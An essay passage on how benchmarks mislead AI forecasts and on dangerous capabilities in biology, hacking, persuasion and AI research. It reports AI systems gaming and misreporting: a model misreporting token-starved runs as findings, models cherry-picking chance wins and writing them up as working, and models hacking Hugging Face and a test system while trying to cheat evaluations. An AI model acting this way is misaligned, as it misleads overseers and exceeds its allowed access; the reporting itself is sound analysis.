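Designers also tend to drop questions that current models already answer, which can change scores enormously. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented a programming benchmark from the company Cognition, with separate results for all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4%, which means it scored roughly 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. If Cognition had published only a third of the tasks, this kind of programming would have looked nearly solved with the easiest third and barely within AI's reach with the hardest.

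The pass mark matters just as much. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks, each with a list of grading criteria. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

Benchmark designers also set the conditions, such as how long a model may work and how much it may spend. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task. A one-hour limit on each attempt would probably have made the older model look much worse.

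### One skill with two arrival dates

Suppose AI systems are learning bookkeeping, and their error rate on each step halves every two years. One test has separate questions about single steps and a pass mark of 90%. A second test has a pass mark of 50%, but each task is a month's accounts, which take 20 steps and count as done only if every step is right. If errors are independent, the chance of getting a whole month's accounts right is the accuracy on one step raised to the 20th power.

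| Year | Errors per step | Score on single steps | Whole sets with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 12% |
| 5 | 5% | 95% | 36% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 60% |

If AI systems pass one bookkeeping test in year 3, a translation test in year 5, and a second bookkeeping test in year 7, then a forecast that bookkeeping would arrive before translation is right by the first bookkeeping test and wrong by the second.

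Results on real tests can differ widely, even between two versions of the same benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives seven models' scores on two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models work through a computer's command line. All seven scored above 80% on version 2.1, but none scored above 58% on version 4. Their order also changed. Cognition's own SWE-2 came first on version 2.1 with 92.8%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 91.4%, but on version 4 it scored 27.3% to Fable's 55.8%.

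### The Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big." A reader knows at once that "it" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque named these pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example. Grammar doesn't determine what "it" means, and Levesque wanted sentences that a machine couldn't solve from statistics about which words occur together. He expected that solving them would require common sense.

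In a 2016 contest on Winograd schemas, the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. By 2019, language models trained further on similar sentences were scoring about 90%. If solving the schemas were the definition of common sense, it would have arrived three years before ChatGPT, in models that could not hold a sensible conversation.

Some Winograd schemas were easier than they looked because they could be solved with word statistics alone. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" either removed or repaired. People often write about removing fallen trees and repairing roofs, so the choice of verb gives away the answer. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI created roughly 44,000 new problems and used an algorithm to filter out those with this kind of giveaway. A model that scored 90% on the original schemas scored 79% on the new ones, while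 people scored 94% on the new ones.

The benchmark's designers assumed that a machine would need common sense to answer the questions because people use it to answer them, but this didn't follow. The result was still an early sign of what training on text could do, since models trained that way went on to learn a great deal about everyday life. However, it was a poor guide to when people could rely on such models.

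### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, after models had saturated most older exams. Specialists in many subjects wrote the questions, and the organisers removed any that the leading models of the time could answer. Phan and colleagues report a best score of 8% on the full set in the paper that introduced the exam.

The screening guaranteed a low score at the start. A model might have known most of what a chemist knows and still scored close to zero, because the organisers had removed the questions it could answer. The screening also made some early improvement likely. An equally good model with different gaps in its knowledge will answer some of the questions that the first one failed, and its higher score will look like progress.

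In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, which in tests like this usually means that the model can search the web and run code. The models that set the 8% record had no tools. A model that can search can look up an obscure fact instead of having to recall it, and it may also come across a discussion of the question itself.

The rise of 66 points therefore reflects both better models and easier conditions. OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that could search and run code, scored 26.6% in February 2025, weeks after the exam came out. The rise from that score is about 48 points. This comparison is also imperfect, because Deep Research used a newer model than those in the original paper and Anthropic's tools may have differed from OpenAI's. But it suggests that a good part of the apparent progress since January 2025 came in the first few weeks, when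 the conditions changed.

The right test conditions depend on the forecast. Someone who predicted what models would know should use scores without tools. If the prediction was about when AI could answer specialists' questions in practice, it is fair to let models use tools, because human researchers also look things up in their work.

### SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 problems is based on a bug reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and must change the code to pass tests the model can't see. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

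In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI had created the Verified set itself, after three engineers reviewed each candidate problem to remove faulty ones. For the new audit, it gave each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts to at least six engineers, who found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

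In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One problem came from a fix for three bugs but described only one, so models that correctly fixed that bug failed the tests for the other two.

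OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that a strong model had found hard, and judged 59.4% of them flawed. The share in the full set is probably much lower, but those 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of it. If they really are close to impossible, a model would be unlikely to score much above 84% without cheating. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

The audit also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software, which contained the parameter that the hidden tests required.

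Bad tests lower a model's score and remembered answers raise it, so it is unclear whether the score should be adjusted up or down. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also calls the benchmark flawed. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems, and in February 2026 it made major upgrades to the software that models use to work on them. A jump in its results at that point could come from the new software rather than better models.

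### Test scores and real work

Even a programming test without these flaws would measure only whether code works. Maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, also care whether they can understand and change it later. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote code that maintainers wouldn't accept.

FrontierCode measures whether a maintainer would merge a change into their project. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They marked some criteria as *blockers*, which a change must meet before they would accept it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets.

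In one task, a model has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place, so the maintainer had made this grounds for rejecting the code.

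Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard with larger tasks and 43% more blockers, some of which check whether a model has fixed every instance of a fault when the request mentions only one. The best model in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 the following month. No attempt can score more than 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have passed every blocker. AI was therefore already writing mergeable code about half the time on difficult tasks, as far as the criteria capture what maintainers want. However, software and language models grade the submissions, and no maintainer reads each one. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that different models used different agent software in the previous version, which may have affected their scores.

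Epoch AI's own trial went further from the usual benchmark by giving models work that its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models got 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, with one attempt at each task and no human help.

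In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch's staff would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who accepted the rest of the report.

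Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the six models in the November round also fell short, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks on a common scale.

The trial is small and covers one unusual employer, whose staff set the standard. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, luck also matters. A model that could do a fifth of such tasks would still fail all 11 about 9% of the time. The trial also has the same selection problem as Humanity's Last Exam, because the researchers removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If they keep removing tasks that AI has learned, "no model met the standard" could stay true for years while AI takes over more of the work.

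Benchmarks of paid work can also contradict each other. OpenAI's GDPval compares models with experts on realistic tasks from many occupations, and Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts. The Remote Labor Index uses complete projects from freelance websites. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that judges found only 2.5% of the best agent's projects acceptable, and HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* put the figure at under 5% in mid-2026. Whether AI could do paid digital work by early 2026 therefore depends on which benchmark is used. Some of the gap reflects real differences in the work, since the freelance projects include game development and product design. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider the tasks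 in both benchmarks more self-contained than a real job, so even a high score on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that AI could replace a freelancer.

### Late adoption and sudden arrivals

A model can lead a benchmark for years before people rely on it, partly because the benchmark's designers have already defined the problem, gathered the files and made sure that mistakes do no harm. Epoch AI's February essay describes how the researcher Anson Ho asked agents to move a finished article onto two websites, a dull job that takes him about two hours. One agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho had to watch it the whole time, which removed most of the benefit.

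A skill can seem to appear suddenly when it becomes reliable enough to use. In the bookkeeping example, the error rate falls at a constant pace throughout. Between years 3 and 7, the benchmark score on single steps rises only from 90% to 97.5%, but the success rate on the whole sets of accounts that a firm wants rises from 12% to 60%. People following the benchmark would think that progress had nearly stopped during the period when the skill became useful.

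Programming ability seems to have jumped in late 2025, but the standard benchmark barely showed it. In the six months before OpenAI's audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, because the benchmark was too close to its ceiling. FrontierCode, a better benchmark, didn't exist yet. Cognition later ran its hardest tasks on older models, and the newsletter Latent Space (2026) notes that the results show a huge acceleration leading up to December 2025. Programmers noticed the change at the time because agents could suddenly handle much bigger jobs.

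Skills that nobody tests are even more likely to surprise people. If the first benchmark for an ability appears after users have noticed it, there are no earlier scores, and the ability seems to begin when testing did. Testers can sometimes fill in the history by running old models on the benchmark, as Cognition did, but only if those models are still available.

### The case for benchmarks

Overall, benchmarks agree better than their critics' examples suggest, because critics tend to pick the cases where two tests disagree most. Cognition published eight models' scores on both FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, and the two versions put 24 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order. Three of the four reversals involve Cognition's own model, SWE-2, which fell from third place to sixth, so the stricter version didn't favour Cognition's product.

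Those two tests are closely related, so a harder check is to compare the four programming benchmarks on which Cognition reported results for seven models in September 2026, including the two versions of Terminal-Bench. Any two of these benchmarks put 71% to 86% of the pairs of models in the same order, with an average of 77%. Leaving out the weakest model, which came last on all four, lowers the average to 68%. That is clearly better than the 50% expected by chance, but the benchmarks still disagree often enough that someone could choose one that favors a particular model.

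This agreement is about which model is better, but an ordering forecast is about which capability comes first. Two tests can rank every model identically and still imply arrival dates years apart for the same skill, as the two bookkeeping tests would. Benchmarks are therefore better evidence of progress within one kind of task than of the order between kinds. Brand and Burnham defend benchmarks in this limited sense. They expect usefulness to rise along with scores on tests of work, even if a high score doesn't mean full automation.

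The stronger argument for benchmarks is that they let people score forecasts. Of the twelve tasks from the 2016 survey, the Putnam competition was easy to settle because it has a marking scheme, while people still dispute whether AI has achieved the telephone banking and bestseller tasks. Publishing a benchmark also lets other people find its mistakes. OpenAI found mistakes in the original SWE-bench, then selected problems from it for SWE-bench Verified.

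Ho's essay shows how a forecast of real work made without a benchmark can be hard for others to check. He gave even odds that AI would rebuild a complicated interactive web page by late 2027, move an article between websites by mid-2028, and write an article he liked by late 2028 or early 2029. He expects AI to write the article last, even though he finds that easier than building the web page. But AI succeeds at a task only if Ho would want to use the result, so nobody else can say for certain whether his forecast was right.

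## Dangerous capabilities: what was forecast and what arrived

Governments and AI companies have to plan for *dangerous capabilities*, meaning abilities that could enable mass harm or a loss of human control. Forecasters have made predictions about four of them: helping people make biological weapons, hacking, persuasion, and AI research, which could bring the other three sooner.

### Biology

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology when language models would cross several thresholds. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written exam about experiments that have gone wrong. Specialists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own fields.

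In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected that AI would not match the top team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier than most had forecast. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the top team.

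An AI model that can pass an exam about experiments may not be able to help somebody do one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of practical *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. They had an equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols. Everyone could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

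Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chances or cutting them by about three quarters.

Partial progress is more informative, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group got there about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, though the uncertainty interval included no effect. AI probably provided some uplift in mid-2025, but far less than the exam scores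 suggested.

Models can have knowledge before they give novices much practical help, for several reasons. In an exam question, an expert has already described the problem. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter, and make the repair by hand. The models were also less reliable than their scores suggested. They gave usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in a later task that required detailed design. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work.

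Help with one task also adds less to the chance of completing a long procedure. Suppose a novice has a 60% chance of completing the first task, 20% for the second and 50% for the third. If the three are independent, the chance of completing all of them is 6%. An AI that raises the first figure to 75% raises the overall chance only to 7.5%. It could double the overall chance by raising the figure for the second task, at which most novices fail, to 40%.

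Forecasters underestimated this gap. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The ratios in the last column are one median divided by the other.

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
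| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists predicted novices' success rates least accurately, apparently because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Superforecasters predicted those rates better. But the virologists' answers imply the smallest benefit from AI, and their ratio of 1.3 matches Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core tasks. The virologists may have better judged how much AI would help, though with 17 of them that could be luck.

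It is unclear how much of this still holds, because the models in the trial are more than a year old and newer ones might do better. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Their earlier forecasts had been too high, and they may have overcorrected.

### Hacking

In June 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* that he expected the language models of 2030 to be superhuman at hacking, programming and mathematics. Official forecasts were more conservative about the near future. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027.

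The best-scored forecasts come from *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), which surveyed 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. One question was about Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests on which the best known score was then 35%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and Epoch AI reports an actual score of 82%. The respondents were almost exactly right about benchmarks of machine learning research (1.1 forecast, 1.13 actual) and hard mathematics (40% forecast, 40.7% actual).

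Even people who expected rapid progress, and were right about it in other areas, underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores because the scores would look alarming, and this assumption about publicity skewed their forecasts of ability.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an official record up to 2025. Models went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 to about half. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could do expert-level tasks, which usually need more than ten years' experience. The length of the tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. A forecaster who started from one-hour tasks in 2025 and applied that rate would have expected models to complete tasks of three working days in about 2028.

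The dangerous capabilities arrived sooner than forecast. By July 2026 the institute had found that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a task it thought would take human experts several working days.

That month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They used at least three previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI later said that an internal research prototype had mainly driven the attack, and that the models had been running without the safeguards built into its products. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) called the attack the warning that defenders had feared.

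By the "demonstrated" standard, an automated attack on a real system arrived in July 2026, about half a year before the British agency had thought it might. The agency had only called an earlier attack unlikely, so one event doesn't show that its judgement was bad. But its forecast, like the survey's, was too late.

Epoch AI argues that the details of the break-in would have been hard to predict, but that the ability was no surprise. Several independent tests had already shown that the leading models could find unknown flaws in real software and combine them into working attacks. In one case, Mythos had built a way into a web browser that was more reliable than the best human attempts. There had also been a hint that a model might behave this way. When the UK institute accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, the model tried to get into the testing system and set off a security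 alert.

This argument is convincing for anyone who was reading the test results in the summer of 2026. Somebody who tested the models in June could have predicted the break-in weeks ahead. The argument is much less help with earlier forecasts, because nearly all the evidence concerns the same generation of models that did the hacking. Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability shows Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend, so somebody who extended that trend in 2025 would have predicted too late a date for the break-in.

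In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. None of these forecasts had covered such a discovery. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the public faced no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. This too counts only as demonstrated, because a known weakness is not yet an attack. Forecasters who followed hacking contests could easily have missed the discovery, because the weaknesses are mathematical and most of these forecasters did not treat progress in mathematics as a security problem.

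People still disagree about how these capabilities have affected security. In July, Epoch AI thought the strongest models had so far helped defenders more than attackers, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict who can use them for hacking and users had been finding and fixing many serious flaws. But Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI tools in their operations. Restricting access also delays attackers for only a limited time. Testers estimated that GLM 5.2, which anyone can download, had the hacking ability of models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI warns that this lag may not apply to Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, since they broke the trend.

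### Persuasion

In October 2023, Sam Altman wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Unusually, he forecast only the order and gave no date. He also proposed no test, which makes the forecast hard to score.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiments since then. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and the researchers used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Talking with GPT-4o changed people's opinions by 2.9 points more on a 100-point scale, or about 41% more, than reading a short message it had written. The most persuasive combination of methods changed opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained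 a month later.

These are large effects for political persuasion, where a campaign is usually pleased with a point or two. Tailoring the argument to the individual, one of the methods people fear most, added less than a point, whereas extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51% and telling the model to pack its argument with information raised it by up to 27%. The training and the instruction both tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

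These experiments had no human persuaders for comparison, so they don't show that AI is superhuman at persuasion. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) made that comparison. People took a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. Claude, a model now more than two years old, succeeded nearly eight percentage points more often than the human persuaders.

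The human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online, though, so beating them is a low standard for "superhuman". A trial lawyer or a cult leader might be much more persuasive. OpenAI used a stricter standard in late 2024, when it compared its models' arguments with those of users on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. It placed the models between roughly the 80th and 90th percentiles of the human writers, and reserved "superhuman" for anything above the 95th. Bengio and colleagues say only that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experiments.

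Changing someone's answer on a survey is far easier than getting them to vote differently, let alone hand over a password. As of December 2026, AI has probably reached the level of a good human persuader in a short written conversation. Altman's forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted, because nobody can say the order was inverted until superhuman general intelligence arrives. If he had compared persuasion with mathematics instead of general intelligence, his forecast would look wrong by now.

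OpenAI's first safety framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks and could have supplied an official date for when models reached each level. A model would reach "Medium" if its content was about as persuasive as a typical news article, and "High" if it rivalled people who can change the mind of a whole country. Binksmith and colleagues asked their respondents whether each risk would go up a level by the end of 2025. The median chance was 40% for High persuasion and 30% for High in the category that includes biological weapons. A handful of forecasters on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* also thought High persuasion was more likely, by a wider margin (52% to 25%).

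Then in April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. It said it would address the risk in other ways, such as rules for how its models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. These measures may be sensible, but companies' thresholds are among the few public records of when a dangerous capability arrived, and the record for persuasion ends at a time when the evidence is becoming more interesting.

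### AI research

The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought full automation of their own job was decades away. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers about the separate parts of that job and got a more useful answer. The interviewees thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they expected coding to be automated first.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress in coding. At the end of 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already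 solved three between them. The improvement was therefore smaller than the percentage suggests, but the forecast for 2030 was still far too low.

Three tests from 2026 measured more than coding, and their results seem to contradict one another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the most favourable, gave models eight research problems, such as choosing training data. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. Each attempt could use one chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard. A model that reached the same score as the expert in half the time counted as twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

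AI models did much worse in Epoch AI's test. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, then wrote up their methods as if they had worked.

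The third test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Reviewers who had co-written the unpublished papers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

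| Test | What the agent received | What it had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | a problem and a score to improve | the best expert, with 40 hours of chip time | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Owen and Bye | a score to improve, but no method | a published new method | 15% of the gain for Sol, none for Fable 5 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | only a question | a paper fit for a top conference | two rejections |

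Opus 5.5 is newer than the other models, which explains part of the difference but not most of it. Opus 4.8, whose papers were firmly rejected, was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal. It was close to expert level on one test and very poor on another, so the tests must be measuring different things.

One difference is whether success requires a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most adjusted or combined known methods, some changed a component, and none contained a part new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either. With 40 hours and one chip, the way to win is to combine known methods well, so a model can beat the experts at TasteVal without the ability that Owen and Bye were testing.

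Who decides what counts as progress also matters. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from the models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to be sure. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score and had to judge for themselves whether they had answered the question, which they did badly. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and when AI reviewers criticised the drafts, they added caveats instead of changing course.

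The apparent rate of progress also depends on whether the comparison is about speed or the final result. In the same TasteVal runs, models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their best result after the full 40 hours has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

The tests support the expectation of Owen's interviewees in 2024 that engineering would come before ideas. They also show that people still underestimate AI's engineering ability. Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators for predictions in advance, and nine of the 11 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. The same group gave the papers a 30% chance of acceptance, which looks reasonable. But "engineering" here means getting experiments to run. In Epoch AI's test, newer models still failed to match the human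 method even though they had probably seen it in training, so making an idea work well is a further skill.

Uplift, the help AI gives people, may matter sooner than full automation. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a small pilot with one well-defined task, and it compared two models, so it didn't measure the speed-up over working without AI.

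The biggest remaining disagreement is about AI development itself. Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows how much of it depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a clear score. If it is mostly about improving a clear score, TasteVal is the test to watch. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that if their trend continued and carried over to the leading laboratories, the probability that better research judgement alone sets off runaway progress would rise from 51% to 88% in one existing model of AI progress. They call this a naive extrapolation, and none of the 540 submissions contained a new idea, which is a good reason to agree with them.

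### The expected order and the actual one

The forecasts above were mostly about dates or probabilities, but several imply an order. In the table, "Medium" and "High" are levels in OpenAI's original framework.

| Expected first | Expected later | Forecaster | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman hacking (by 2030) | Matching the top virologists in an exam (after 2030) | Steinhardt; experts in Williams and colleagues | inversion: AI passed the exam first |
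| Medium autonomy (65% by end of 2025) | Medium hacking (60%) | respondents to Binksmith and colleagues | right, by a few weeks |
| Medium hacking (60%) | High biology (30%) | the same | right, by about five months |
| High persuasion (40%) | High biology (30%) | the same, and Metaculus | no verdict: OpenAI dropped persuasion |
| Engineering in AI research | Ideas in AI research | interviewees in Owen | right so far |
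| Superhuman persuasion | Superhuman general intelligence | Altman | undecided |

Three pairs in the right order, one in the wrong order and two undecided is a decent record, and better than that of the surveys on mathematics and robots, but it makes the forecasts look better than they were. Respondents gave Medium autonomy and Medium hacking almost the same chance, and OpenAI's models reached the two levels within weeks of each other, so that order could easily have been reversed. Hacking had to reach only Medium, while biology had to reach High, so their order is little evidence of which danger is nearer. The inversion is also weak evidence, because it combines forecasts by different people using different standards. The pair from AI research is the best evidence of the group, because the interviewees were comparing two parts of one job.

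Companies' own thresholds give another order:

| Date | Company | Threshold | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Medium persuasion (borderline) | GPT-4o |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Medium biology | o1-preview |
| January 2025 | OpenAI | Medium autonomy | o3-mini |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Medium hacking | Deep Research |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | extra safeguards, mainly for biological weapons | Claude Opus 4 |
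| July 2025 | OpenAI | High biology | ChatGPT Agent |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | High hacking | GPT-5.3-Codex |

The April 2025 framework replaced autonomy with a category for AI self-improvement, in which OpenAI still rated its models below High in February 2026. The change also made the forecasts harder to score. Binksmith and colleagues thought it made the biology question impossible to settle, but Epoch AI later counted that question as a yes.

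Persuasion reached the lower level first, as Altman might have guessed, but biology reached the higher level well before hacking. In the outside world, hacking has come before biology. AI carried out a real break-in in July 2026, while the one large laboratory trial in biology found only a modest, uncertain benefit to novices.

The two orders differ because companies do not wait for proof. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their safeguards for biology when they could no longer rule out that a model would help a novice, which is much easier to establish than that it does help. OpenAI gave the same kind of reason for its hacking rating. This is the right way to run a safety policy, because waiting for proof could mean waiting for an epidemic. But it means that a model reaches a threshold when the company stops being confident that it is safe, and a forecaster who treats that date as the date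 the danger arrived will put biology too early.

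## Ways to forecast which dangerous capability comes next

Safeguards take time to build, so developers want to know which dangerous capability to prepare for first. They could predict the order from the causes of progress, from a common scale of ability and difficulty, or from past trends. None of these methods has much of a track record on dangerous capabilities, so most of the evidence on how well they work comes from ordinary capabilities.

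### Scoring the causes

Capabilities have tended to arrive sooner when AI had plenty of data to learn from, a computer could check the answers, attempts were cheap, customers would pay, and the task required no physical work. At the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, a forecaster could have scored four dangerous capabilities on these conditions. In this illustration, 2 means the condition favored AI progress, 1 means the picture was mixed, and 0 means the condition was unfavorable.

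| Danger | Data | Checkability | Running cost | Demand | No physical work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Hacking | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| AI research | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Biological weapons | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

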